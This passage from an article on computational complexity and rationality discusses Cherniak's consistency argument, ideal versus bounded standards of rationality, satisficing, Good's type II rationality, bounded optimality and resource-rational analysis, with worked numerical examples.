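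The arithmetic is correct. A truth table for 138 propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. The machine checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, which by current measurements is about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In the 13.8 billion years since the universe began, it could have checked about 8 × 10⁴⁰ rows, enough for at most 135 propositions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the calculation with 140 beliefs and mistakenly gives a 43-digit number of pairs to check. 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, and the 43-digit number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of rows in the truth table. Checking every pair would be easy, but it wouldn't show that the beliefs are consistent as a whole. For example, any two of the statements "Anna or Boris comes", "Anna doesn't come" and "Boris doesn't come" can be true together, but all three can't.

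The limit of about 136 also depends on using truth tables. If every belief is an "or" statement joining at most three simple propositions or their negations, a method that takes about 1.31ⁿ steps would let Cherniak's machine test roughly 350 propositions. With the same method, an ordinary computer running a billion steps a second would test his 138 propositions in about six months. People have far more than 350 beliefs, so his calculation still illustrates exponential growth well, but it doesn't prove that testing consistency is infeasible.

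### What a finite reasoner cannot do

Closure is impossible for a simpler reason. Infinitely many statements follow from any belief, and Dantas (2017), in *No rationality through brute-force*, points out that a reasoner with finite memory can't store infinitely many beliefs. Most of the consequences are also too long for anyone to state in a lifetime. A defender of closure could weaken the standard so that a person must believe a consequence only when she considers whether it is true. That person would then need a way to tell whether any given statement follows from her beliefs, and no tractable way exists for propositional logic unless P = NP.

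With slightly richer beliefs, we no longer need that qualification. Suppose the host believes that every guest who drives is a vegetarian, and that some vegetarian is bringing wine. These beliefs use "every" and "some" but mention only properties of single guests, not relations between them such as being married. *Computational Complexity Theory* lists testing such beliefs for consistency as complete for NEXP, a class defined like NP except that certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. With sixty properties there are 2⁶⁰ possible kinds of guest, and a fairly short set of beliefs can require nearly all of them to exist. NEXP includes EXP, which contains problems outside P, so this problem has no polynomial-time method even if P = NP. If the host also has beliefs about relations, no mechanical procedure can test every such set of beliefs for consistency.

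These results still concern the hardest cases, and a reasoner's actual beliefs may be easy to test. So the second premise is true only if it means that no feasible policy would keep her beliefs consistent *whatever* she came to believe. It doesn't follow that she is never obliged to be consistent. She may well be obliged to notice that "Anna is coming" contradicts "Anna isn't coming".

A standard of consistency also doesn't require anyone to check anything, since a person whose beliefs are all true satisfies it without making any inferences. She could even guarantee that her beliefs are consistent by being very cautious about what she believes, as Cherniak allows. If the host believes only statements such as "Anna is coming" and "Boris isn't", she just has to make sure that she doesn't list anyone as both coming and not coming. She can add rules such as "if Anna and Boris both come, so does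 Clara", because there is a polynomial-time method for testing whether statements of this kind, which logicians call *Horn clauses*, are consistent. But she would have to give up "Anna or Boris is coming", even if both had promised her that one of them would come. So staying consistent while also believing what the evidence supports is the task that is infeasible in general.

For obligations, "can" has to mean that a person has some way of doing the thing that doesn't rely on luck. Some consistent set of beliefs fits the host's evidence, and nothing prevents her from holding exactly those beliefs, so there is a sense in which she can do this. In the same sense, anyone can open a safe without knowing the combination, because she can turn the dial to any number. If a child were locked in a safe with a million possible combinations, we wouldn't say that a bystander ought to have opened it at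 the first attempt.

### If P = NP

For beliefs in propositional logic, the second premise requires that P ≠ NP. This seems to make rationality depend on the wrong sort of fact. Whether people ought to be consistent seems like a question philosophers can settle by reflection, without a theorem about Turing machines.

The answer to P versus NP would make little difference by itself. Suppose P = NP but nobody has found a fast method. Levin's procedure would then take polynomial time, but its enormous constant slowdown would make it useless, so people would be no better at testing their beliefs than they are now. Suppose instead that P ≠ NP, but somebody finds a method that is slow only on sets of beliefs that no human being will ever have. People with computers could then test their beliefs, and we might reasonably expect them to. Their obligations depend on the methods available to them, and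 P ≠ NP is only evidence about what those methods could be. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted a well-known hypothesis about how hard it is to test consistency, but they changed nobody's obligations, because they save no time on any formula that would fit into a computer.

Other obligations depend on discoveries in the same way. Doctors today often have a duty to prescribe penicillin that they did not have in 1900. We also don't have to wait for a proof that P ≠ NP. Thagard (1993), in *Computational Tractability and Conceptual Coherence*, asked why computer scientists believe the conjecture without a proof, and linked the answer to how well it fits with the rest of what they accept and helps to explain it. That seems enough for deciding what to expect of people.

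It would be much stranger if discovering an algorithm could change what is *wrong* with inconsistent beliefs. They can't all be true, whatever anyone discovers about algorithms. A philosopher who cares about this defect will probably reject the first premise instead of the second.

### Standards that nobody can meet

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that a belief can be justified for a person who can't form it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds detail to one of their cases by describing Belinda, whose son is on trial. The evidence shows that he is guilty, but she is too distressed to assess it. Most people would say that her evidence still supports believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also mention grades that most students can't achieve, and standards of artistic excellence that no one can meet.

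Belinda's case is persuasive, but distress stops her from reaching the right verdict, and a juror with the same evidence could reach it. In contrast, no feasible policy would let anyone meet a standard of perfect consistency. The grading example has the same weakness. A teacher can reasonably set a standard that a particular class won't reach, but it would be unreasonable to require something no student could do for an A, such as proving that 0 = 1.

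David Christensen has a better defence in *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004). He thinks coherence can be part of perfect rationality even if nobody can achieve it, because we may use a standard to evaluate people without using it to guide what they do. Engineers similarly measure engines against a limit that no real engine reaches. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work, and engineers don't consider an engine faulty just because it does less.

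Some philosophers reply that epistemology should give useful advice and that an unattainable standard gives none. Christensen answers that epistemology also aims to understand what rationality is. A review of his book *Putting Logic in its Place* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* accepts this answer but finds serious difficulties in any account of human rationality that treats coherence as an ideal.

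Christensen doesn't defend consistency for all-or-nothing beliefs. A historian may have good reason to believe each of the 500 statements in her book and also to believe that at least one of them is wrong, since books of this length usually contain mistakes. Her 501 beliefs can't all be true, yet none of them seems unreasonable. Degrees of belief avoid the problem. If she is 99 per cent sure of each statement and treats the possible errors as independent, coherence requires her to be more than 99 per cent sure that the book contains an error. Anyone persuaded by this example already has a non-computational reason to reject the consistency standard, so the computational argument has to be aimed at coherence, where the corresponding problem is also NP-hard.

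Declan Smithies defends an even more demanding ideal. He holds that everyone always has sufficient justification to be certain of every logical truth, whether or not they can recognise it as one. He answers the objection from our cognitive limits by distinguishing an ideal standard of rationality, which ignores those limits, from non-ideal standards, which take them into account. A student who is 60 per cent confident of a logical truth she hasn't managed to prove falls short of the ideal standard, but her confidence may be fully rational by a non-ideal one.

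If we accept this distinction, "ought implies can" applies to the obligations we hold people responsible for but not to ideals. The argument then shows that we shouldn't criticise people for every failure of coherence. It leaves open whether a coherent person would be more rational than the rest of us.

A case from Christensen (2007) is harder for defenders of the ideal. Suppose a woman correctly proves a logical truth and becomes certain of it. She then learns that someone has probably slipped her a drug that makes people accept bad proofs without noticing. It seems she should become less confident, because she has strong evidence that her reasoning is unreliable. But coherence requires her to stay certain. Christensen concluded that even a flawless reasoner in her position would have to violate some ideal of rationality. If so, being as coherent as possible isn't always the best way to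 respond to evidence, even for a reasoner with unlimited time.

### Getting closer to coherence

An ideal that nobody can reach might still guide people if they ought to come as close to it as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a common account of how ideal standards apply to people. A careful adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency seems more rational than a young child who checks few. The step from the premises to the conclusion would then matter less, because people would be obliged to approximate coherence rather than achieve it.

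Whether approximating coherence is worthwhile depends on why coherence is valuable. Julia Staffel discusses this in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), drawing partly on work with Glauber De Bona. Suppose the host gives probability 0.7 to "Clara is coming" and 0.5 to "Clara isn't coming". These add up to 1.2 instead of the required 1. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4.

We can measure the host's inaccuracy by adding the squares of her errors. It is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if Clara comes and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if Clara stays at home. With degrees of belief of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.72, so the host would be more accurate whatever Clara did. Moving only halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, would also help, giving 0.325 and 0.725. A bookmaker who sold her a $1 ticket on each statement at her own prices would make a certain profit of 20 cents at first, 10 cents after the halfway move and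 nothing after the full move. Staffel and De Bona showed that, for suitable measures of distance and accuracy, moving straight towards the nearest coherent degrees of belief makes a person more accurate in every possible case and reduces the losses that a bookmaker can guarantee.

Other ways of becoming more coherent lack this guarantee. The host could move from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.05, which are perfectly coherent. If Clara then stayed at home, the host's score would be about 1.8 instead of 0.74. So advice to be more coherent is poor unless it includes the direction in which to change the probabilities.

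Finding the direction that leads toward coherence can be as hard as achieving it. Computing the distance from a person's degrees of belief to the nearest coherent ones is NP-hard, because it would reveal whether hers were already coherent, which is itself NP-hard to decide. Being nearly consistent can be just as difficult. Suppose each of her beliefs is a disjunction of three different letters, some perhaps negated, and she wants a valuation that makes as many of them true as possible. If she assigns truth values by tossing coins, each belief has a one in eight chance of being false, so on average 7/8 of them are true, and a simple method always achieves at least that fraction. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even if all the beliefs could be true together.

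The guarantee of greater accuracy faces a further difficulty when the uncertainty is about logic or mathematics. It covers all *logically possible* cases, and a person unsure of a mathematical fact doesn't know which cases those are. Suppose she gives each of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π a probability of 10 per cent, and the digit is 7. Raising her probability for 7 to 91 per cent and lowering the others to 1 per cent each would bring her closer to full coherence and make her more accurate. But if she did this on a hunch, she would be lucky rather than rational, because the same shift towards 3 would have looked equally good from her point of view.

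Staffel also argues that people who fall short of the ideal don't always do best by using an ideal reasoner's rules to form new beliefs. Long proofs make this plausible. An ideal reasoner can be certain of a conclusion after 200 valid steps. A person who makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake, so if she copied the ideal reasoner's certainty, she would often be certain of false statements.

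Defenders of the ideal sometimes compare it to the ideal gas laws, which treat gas molecules as points without size and are nearly right for real gases. Cherniak thinks this comparison is wrong for many decisions. If somebody had to settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) to choose the best action, she would do no better than chance. He compares the ideal in such cases to the theory of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

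Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, makes a distinction that helps to decide between the two comparisons. Some idealisations are purely quantitative and reversible, as when we ignore friction and add it back later as a correction. Others are irreversible, or "degenerate". Unlimited reasoning looks like a mixture of the two. The host's 0.7 and 0.5 need only a small correction. But a reasoner who sees every consequence at once doesn't have to decide what to think about next or what to keep in mind, so studying her and adding a correction can't teach us how to make those decisions well.

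### Minimal rationality

Cherniak's own proposal starts from how we predict what people will do. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where a woman has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and watches her run to fetch the photograph. Holmes can predict this because he assumes that she wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and will act on what she wants and believes.

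Such predictions would be impossible if having beliefs required no rationality at all. Suppose we say a man believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he is standing below the dam, and that he doesn't want to drown. If he never drew even the most obvious and useful conclusions from his beliefs, we couldn't expect him to run, and we would have no reason to say he had these beliefs. But if having beliefs required *perfect* rationality, no human being would have any, and Holmes could predict nothing. Cherniak calls insisting on perfection "a sulk because of human finitude". He concludes that a believer must make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to her and eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise, but not necessarily all of either.

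Daniel Dennett asked what could justify setting the standard of rationality anywhere between nothing and perfection. Cherniak answers that it depends on the creature's psychology. People easily get from "if p, then q" to "if not q, then not p", but find some inferences that involve both "all" and "some" much harder, so failing to make the easy inference counts more against someone's rationality. Memory matters too. A woman who has in mind both that her trumpet makes the landlord angry and that she is playing it will almost certainly draw the conclusion. If she hasn't put the two thoughts together, her failure to draw it is much less surprising. Cherniak (1983) argues that the structure of human memory bears directly on philosophical questions about rationality, in response to the suspicion that such forgetfulness interests only teachers and engineers.

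The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that Cherniak's "some but not all" condition is too permissive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who removes only a few inconsistencies, and only on Tuesdays, but still satisfies the condition. This objection would be serious if Cherniak had meant the condition as a standard of good reasoning, but he meant it as a condition for having beliefs at all, so a person who satisfies it may still reason badly.

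Cherniak has a separate and stricter standard for reasoning well. A person ought to make all the sound inferences that are feasible for her and that, according to her beliefs, would help her get what she wants, and no others. This standard fits "ought implies can" better than closure does, but only if the limit of feasibility applies to all the inferences she makes in a given period. A million inferences that take a second each are feasible individually, yet nobody could make them all in one day. She therefore has to choose among inferences. Choosing well takes further inferences, so she would face an endless regress if she always had to reason about what to infer. Cherniak therefore holds that mechanisms other than reasoning, some innate and some learned, must do most of the selecting. If he is right, a person can satisfy his standard, but mostly not by trying to follow it.

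### Clutter

Most of the inferences Cherniak tells us not to make are easy. In *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman based a separate objection to closure on this fact. From "Anna is coming" the host could infer "Anna is coming or Boris is coming", "Anna is coming or the moon is full", and so on without end. Each inference would take only a moment, but she would gain nothing from it. Harman's principle is that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivialities, because time and memory are limited and trivialities would leave less of both for the things they care about.

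Harman also distinguished between what a person's beliefs imply and what she should infer. Suppose a woman believes that the bakery is open on Mondays and that today is Monday. These beliefs imply that the bakery is open. If she finds it dark and locked, she should give up one of the two beliefs instead of concluding that it is open, but logic doesn't determine which one. For this reason, *Epistemic virtues, metavirtues, and computational complexity* names a group of intellectual virtues after Harman. They include the stubbornness to reject a surprising conclusion and reconsider the premises when that is wiser. A second group, named after Cherniak, includes the foresight that keeps a reasoner from getting lost in useless consequences.

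The argument from clutter doesn't depend on complexity theory, because useless conclusions would still be useless if P = NP and everyone could reach them in polynomial time. But it is an argument only against adding beliefs, and a person can also become more consistent by removing some. It also doesn't apply when she has a reason to care whether a conclusion follows. An engineer who needs to know whether a circuit can ever fail isn't cluttering her mind when she asks whether a formula of 200 letters is valid. If we excuse her for not knowing the answer, it must be because she can't feasibly find it, which is Cherniak's reason and not Harman's.

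### Reasoning by brute force

For Harman and Cherniak, efficiency matters because time and memory are scarce and people have other uses for them. One could hold that this reason is practical and has no bearing on how rational a person's beliefs are. Dantas argues that efficiency also has epistemic value.

He describes reasoning as a sequence of stages, at each of which the reasoner makes another inference and updates her beliefs. The beliefs that she would eventually hold and never give up, if she could go on for ever, are her *stable* beliefs. Dantas interprets the usual models of an omniscient reasoner as describing these stable beliefs. Maximum rationality is then something that a finite reasoner can approach but never reach, and he argues as follows:

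1. As a finite reasoner's time and memory increase, a polynomial method of inference would take her further along the sequence than an exponential one, and the difference would grow without limit.
2. So, under those conditions, a polynomial method would bring her closer to maximum rationality.
3. Whatever brings a reasoner closer to maximum rationality, under conditions that matter to epistemology, is itself relevant to epistemology.
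4. Therefore the computational complexity of a person's methods of inference is relevant to epistemology.

The first premise follows from the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. If reaching stage n takes one reasoner n² steps and another 2ⁿ, then with about a trillion steps the first reaches stage one million and the second reaches stage 40. Dantas is comparing methods, and how fast the number of steps a method needs grows with n doesn't depend on who uses it. So he doesn't think a person becomes less rational because her memory gets worse, or more rational by taking a pill that makes her think faster.

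One of Dantas's examples is satisfiability for formulas with at most two items in each bracket. A reasoner could go through the truth table, which has 2⁶⁰ rows for sixty letters, or she could use a method that Melven Krom published in 1967, which combines brackets. From "Anna or Boris comes" and "if Anna comes, so does Clara", she derives "Boris or Clara comes". Each new bracket also has at most two items, and sixty letters allow fewer than 7,300 such brackets, so she soon runs out of new ones. If she has derived both a letter and its negation by then, the formula is unsatisfiable; otherwise it is satisfiable. Computer scientists often associate exponential methods with blind search through every possibility, and polynomial methods with understanding the problem. Dantas accepts this and concludes that there is no rationality through brute force.

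The second premise is the weakest. Getting further along a sequence of inferences brings a reasoner closer to her stable beliefs only in the sense that she has completed more of the sequence. If she uses the extra stages to derive consequences such as "Anna is coming or the moon is full", she has more of the beliefs she would hold in the end but understands nothing better. To rule this out, we would have to specify which consequences are worth having, and Dantas does not do so in his argument. The comparison also holds only for reasoners with enough time. When time is short, an exponential method with a base close to 1 can get further than a polynomial method with a large exponent.

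Dantas's conclusion is still plausible in a weaker form. If two people want to know the same things and have the same amount of time, the one with the better method will learn more of them, which is an epistemic gain and not just a convenience.

He suggests that a rational reasoner should have a polynomial method "if possible", a qualification he adds because NP-complete problems probably have none. This norm therefore probably gives no guidance on those problems, even though some exponential methods, such as the 1.31ⁿ one, are far faster than others.

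## Ideal reasoners with limited resources

Even when every method available to a person takes exponential time, she does better with a faster one. Several theories of rationality cover this case because they set a standard for reasoning with the time and memory a person actually has. They disagree about whether the standard applies to her choice, the thinking that leads to it, or her general method of thinking. The oldest of these theories doesn't require any of the three to be the best possible.

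### Taking the first acceptable offer

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices work out the value of every option, as economic theory assumed. He described a simpler procedure. For example, a woman selling her house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches that price. Simon later named this *satisficing*. Her threshold, or *aspiration level*, tends to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

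Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In each of two positions he tried, he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

Simon worked out what the seller would have to do if she were an optimiser who took the cost of searching into account. Suppose she must sell within three days and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day she accepts any offer, which gives her $15,000 on average. On the second day she should refuse anything below $15,000, so reaching that day without a sale is worth $16,000 to her on average. On the first day she should therefore refuse anything below $16,000. This policy earns her about $16,670 on average,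 compared with about $16,330 if she simply accepts $15,000 or more on the first two days and any offer on the last.

So satisficing costs her about $340, but she can calculate the better policy only if she knows the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon thought that real sellers don't know these probabilities, or what further searching would cost them. They start with a high price, see what people offer, and adjust.

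Satisficing is incomplete as a standard of rationality because it doesn't determine where the threshold should be. A seller who would take $12,000 on the first day is satisficing too. If we say her threshold is too low, we need another standard to judge it by.

### Counting the cost of thinking

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, from "type II" rationality, which still maximises expected utility but subtracts the utility lost to the time and effort of deliberation.

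Suppose a host can hold either two small dinners, which she values at 10 in total, or one large one, which she values at 30 if some seating plan meets all her guests' conditions and at 0 if none does. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that such a plan exists. The large dinner has an expected value of 0.3 × 30 = 9, so if she decides without working out whether a plan exists, she should hold the small ones and get 10. If she works it out first, she will hold the large dinner when there is a plan and the small ones when there isn't, which gives an expected value of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. The computation raises her expected payoff by 6, so it is worth doing only if she values the time and effort it takes at less than 6.

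Thinking benefits her only through the chance that it will change her decision. If she valued the small dinners at 31, no result could change her decision, and even a very small computation would be a waste.

She may also have a choice of computations. Suppose the full one reduces her payoff by 5, while a rough check reduces it by 1 and gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If she follows the rough check, she correctly holds the large dinner 24 per cent of the time and holds the small ones 62 per cent of the time. Her average payoff before the reduction is 0.24 × 30 + 0.62 × 10 = 13.4. After the reductions, she averages 12.4 with the rough check and 11 with the full computation. The rough check is therefore the type II rational choice, even though she knows it will be wrong one time in five.

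A coherent Bayesian would already be certain whether a seating plan exists, so she would gain nothing from thinking. To allow for the host's uncertainty, Good used probabilities that can change through thought alone, which he called dynamic probabilities.

Good applied his idea to chess, where thinking uses up time on the clock. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian explain the difficulty with this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). To be type II rational, a player would have to examine whichever sequence of positions leads to the best move before time runs out. Choosing that sequence is often harder than choosing a move, and it takes time from the same clock. They also point out that the procedure Good recommended for chess was simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal by his own definition.

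### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to evaluate whole programs, where earlier theories evaluated single decisions or the thinking behind them. Let M be a machine and L(M) the set of programs that it can run. Let **E** be a set of environments that the machine may find itself in, each with a probability p(E), and let U measure how good a course of events is. The value of a program l is then

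V(l, M, **E**) = the sum, over all E in **E**, of p(E) × U(what happens when l runs on M in E).

A program is *bounded-optimal* if no program in L(M) has a higher value:

l\* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L(M),

where "argmax" means whichever program makes V largest.

The formula has no separate penalty for time spent thinking. Slow thinking already lowers V because events continue while the program computes. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose perfect moves, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose every tournament game on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish feasible behaviour from computable behaviour, because a machine must produce the right output at the right moment, not just eventually.

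Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any of 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ programs. At least one of them would have the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters, even if it played far from perfectly.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that sorts mail and has to read each address before the next letter arrives. In a simplified version, the machine has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. The next letter arrives at a random moment within ten seconds. The 7-second method finishes in time for only 30 per cent of letters, so it sorts 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of all letters correctly. The 5-second method finishes in time for half of them and sorts 25 per cent correctly. No sequence of methods does better, so the ideal program for this machine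 can omit its most accurate method.

In a fuller simulation, the machine had 40 neural networks of different speeds. The best single network did about 7 per cent worse than the best sequence, which ran quick networks first so that the machine had an answer ready if a letter came early. The improvement required no extra computing power.

### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists have applied the same idea to people. In the method that John Anderson named *rational analysis*, a researcher specifies a person's goal and environment, makes minimal assumptions about her computational limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. Critics asked why the assumptions should be minimal when they could be accurate. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's *resource-rational analysis* of 2020 puts the limits in explicitly. The researcher lists the mental strategies that a brain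 could carry out and looks for the strategy h that maximises

the expected value of h's results − the expected cost of carrying h out.

If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions about their goals, strategies or costs and tries again.

One popular hypothesis is that people sample from memory instead of calculating with all their evidence. David Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* gives the example of classifying a distant tree by recalling a few possibilities and choosing the most frequent. Suppose that, for each tree, a woman's evidence makes one kind 70 per cent likely and another 30 per cent likely, and that she samples the kinds in those proportions. If she takes one sample, she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she goes with the majority of three, she is right about 61 per cent of the time. Even if she calculated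 perfectly, she would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose that each sample takes her a second and walking to the next tree takes five. With one sample per tree, she classifies ten trees a minute and gets 5.8 of them right. With three, she classifies 7.5 and gets 4.6 right, so one sample is better. If each mistake cancels out a correct answer, however, three samples are best, earning her 1.7 points a minute compared with 1.6 for either one or five. If only correct answers count, she makes the best use of her time by taking one sample, though a psychologist who saw her choose the less likely kind of tree 30 per cent of the time might call her irrational.

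Thomas Icard argued in 2018 that this changes the case for Bayesian models of the mind. A researcher can start with agents for whom computation uses up limited resources and look for the conditions under which the best of them would be approximately Bayesian, rather than assuming from the start that rational people are coherent.

The risk is that we can make almost any behaviour optimal by choosing the right assumptions about how long each step takes and how much the person minds delays and mistakes. If the woman took seven samples per tree, we could suppose that she especially hates mistakes. Resource-rational explanations therefore need evidence for these assumptions that doesn't come from the behaviour they explain, such as measurements of how long each step takes.

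### Deciding how long to think

Comparing the full computation with the rough check also took the host some thought, since she had to estimate that the check was 80 per cent reliable and then do several sums. Whether those sums were worth doing depends on the time and effort they took and their likely benefit, which she would also have to estimate. If rationality requires her to justify each stage of thinking by a further stage, she can never begin.

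Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes two common responses to this regress. One weakens the norm, for instance by letting her satisfice. The other evaluates her action only indirectly, by whether the deliberation that produced it was rational. His own response, *level separation*, evaluates the action and the deliberation separately. Suppose a seating plan does exist, but finding it would take the host a year. She may be rational to stop thinking after an hour, even though her evidence, fully worked out, may not support holding the small dinners. These verdicts don't conflict, because one is about her deliberation and the other is about her action, and neither depends on a verdict about some higher level of thought.

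Bounded optimality stops the regress in another way. The time a program spends deciding how to think, or deciding whether to decide, already counts in V. Each program is finite, so there is no endless series to complete. The best program might not reason about its own reasoning at all.

In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman looked for a point at which further levels of thinking about one's own thoughts would make no difference. In a note to *Epistemic virtues, metavirtues, and computational complexity*, Adam Morton reports Lipman's result that an agent's thoughts, thoughts about thoughts and so on can reach an equilibrium under quite general conditions, but that there is no general way to tell where it lies.

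### Virtues that only limited thinkers need

Morton thinks that in human beings the regress ends in traits of character. By his definition, an *epistemic virtue* must help a person reach the truth or some other intellectual goal in some circumstances but not others, and must give her something she couldn't get just by reasoning correctly. A being with unlimited computing power would therefore have no use for a sense of when to abandon a proof, since it could calculate the answer. People usually can't, and some are better than others at judging when to give up.

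His argument that we need such traits starts from how quickly we have to draw conclusions. A walker who sees a bear on the path must connect it at once with what she knows about bears. A process this fast can't also test each new belief for consistency with all her others, so contradictions will accumulate. She has to divide her effort among drawing conclusions, looking for contradictions and repairing them. The best division depends on how hard her beliefs are to check, which she normally can't easily find out in advance.

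Morton supports this with a theorem about problem-solving in general. Each question has some quick route to its answer, but no quick method can pick the right route for every question. For example, given any formula, either a program that just prints "satisfiable" or one that just prints "unsatisfiable" immediately gives the right answer. But a fast method for picking the right program for every formula would itself be a fast method for deciding satisfiability, which can't exist unless P = NP.

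In one of Morton's examples, a psychologist who is good at designing experiments depends on a colleague for statistics. The colleague recommends a randomising device that works, although his explanation, which she only partly follows, contains a subtle mistake. She couldn't have inferred from her evidence that she should trust him here. Morton would credit her with a virtue, rather than luck, only if her trust was sensitive to the circumstances, so that she would have been less likely to rely on him where his advice was bad.

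We can acquire such traits without superhuman powers, because we can develop them over years. A problem that is too hard to solve in a minute may be manageable for someone who has spent a decade on similar ones. She may then be able to extend her skill to new kinds of problem, though she will rarely be able to explain how she does it or know beforehand when it will succeed. Morton calls this ability to extend a skill a *metavirtue*.

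### When the best method is too hard to find

Leaving the choice of method to nature, education or an engineer would stop the regress, but they have limited resources too. Someone who tried all 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ chess programs could in principle find the best, since each tournament game ends in a fixed time. The problem is therefore computable but intractable, like building truth tables for large sets of beliefs.

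A designer can sometimes find the best option much faster than by trying them all. The 40 networks in the mail-sorting simulation can form about a trillion sequences worth considering, but Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best one by filling in a table, which takes roughly 1.3 million steps. Even this small problem becomes hard, however, if the arrival times follow an arbitrary pattern that the designer can only look up one moment at a time. Russell and Subramanian cite a proof by John Binder that any algorithm then needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. They also concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the designer has a larger range of programs to choose from.

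Defenders of rational analysis often reply that people only act *as if* they performed the model's calculations. Iris van Rooij, Cory Wright, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham examined five interpretations of this phrase in 2018 and concluded that none of them solves the problem of intractability. If a person's behaviour matches an intractable model in every situation the model covers, some process in that person must produce it, and no feasible process can, even one whose steps differ from the model's.

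Resource rationality avoids this objection as long as it attributes to people only strategies that require little computation, but it must still explain how people come to have the best of these strategies. Maria Otworowska, van Rooij and others argued in the same year that fitting a "toolbox" of simple rules to an environment is itself intractable in general. Evolution and learning have had a long time to do this fitting, but not the exponential time that an intractable problem can require.

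A better reply is that we use the theory to evaluate designs, not to instruct the agent. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, whether or not anybody could have found it. MacFie takes a similar position about methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. He assumes that the person building the model can analyse any method completely. He admits that this is false, but modelling her uncertainty too would start a regress. On this assumption, the best feasible method is the rational choice even if we can't yet construct it.

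This reply is right about the definition, but it gives up much of what made bounded ideals attractive. Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, holds that a principle of rational choice should help people choose. In his view, a principle that requires a brute-force search amounts to a definition of "best" and the instruction to "just pick the best thing". He assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false, but the algorithms that refuted it are too slow to weaken his complaint in practice. Someone who replies that the theory only evaluates designs accepts that it doesn't help people choose.

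It also becomes less clear that a bounded ideal satisfies "ought implies can". The machine can run its bounded-optimal program, whereas no machine could stay perfectly consistent whatever it came to believe. But if anyone can find that program only by luck, the designer is like the bystander who doesn't know the combination of the safe. We couldn't blame her for failing to install the program, so the bounded optimum is an unattainable ideal for her, much as perfect coherence is for the rest of us.

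It remains a more useful ideal in one respect, because we can often show that one program is better than another on a given machine without knowing which program is best, as in the comparison of the 5-second and 7-second methods. If we judged those methods by accuracy alone, we would rank them in the wrong order.

### A different ideal for every machine

If the mail-sorting machine were twice as fast, its ideal program would change. The 7-second method would take 3.5 seconds and sort 45.5 per cent of letters correctly, compared with 37.5 per cent for the 5-second method. Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality a "machine-dependent standard" of rationality. By this standard, if a device can hold only one program, and that program rejects every letter, the device is bounded-optimal. This may seem to imply that anyone can become an ideal reasoner by having few enough abilities.

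The consequence is harmless if we distinguish how well a program uses its machine from how well the program and machine perform together. V measures both. The rejecting device has the highest value that its hardware allows, but that value is far lower than the ordinary sorter's. We make the same distinction when we say that a beginner played as well as she could and still lost badly.

Russell and Subramanian also offer a standard that ignores constant factors in machine speed, much as we often ignore constant factors in running times. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some constant k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. This standard permits some very general designs. For example, if we don't know how much time a machine will have, we can have it run the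 best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keep the best answer so far. If the deadline turns out to be T, one of these methods is meant for a deadline between T and 2T, and running it and all the earlier ones takes less than 4T. A machine four times as fast therefore does at least as well by time T as the original machine would have done if we had known T in advance.

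To apply a theory of bounded rationality to people, we first have to decide which of their limitations to treat as fixed. Jennifer Carr objected in 2022 that such theories lower the standard for someone with a small memory or slow processing, but not for someone who is overconfident or relies on bad rules of thumb. She thinks any sharp line between these two kinds of limitation would be arbitrary.

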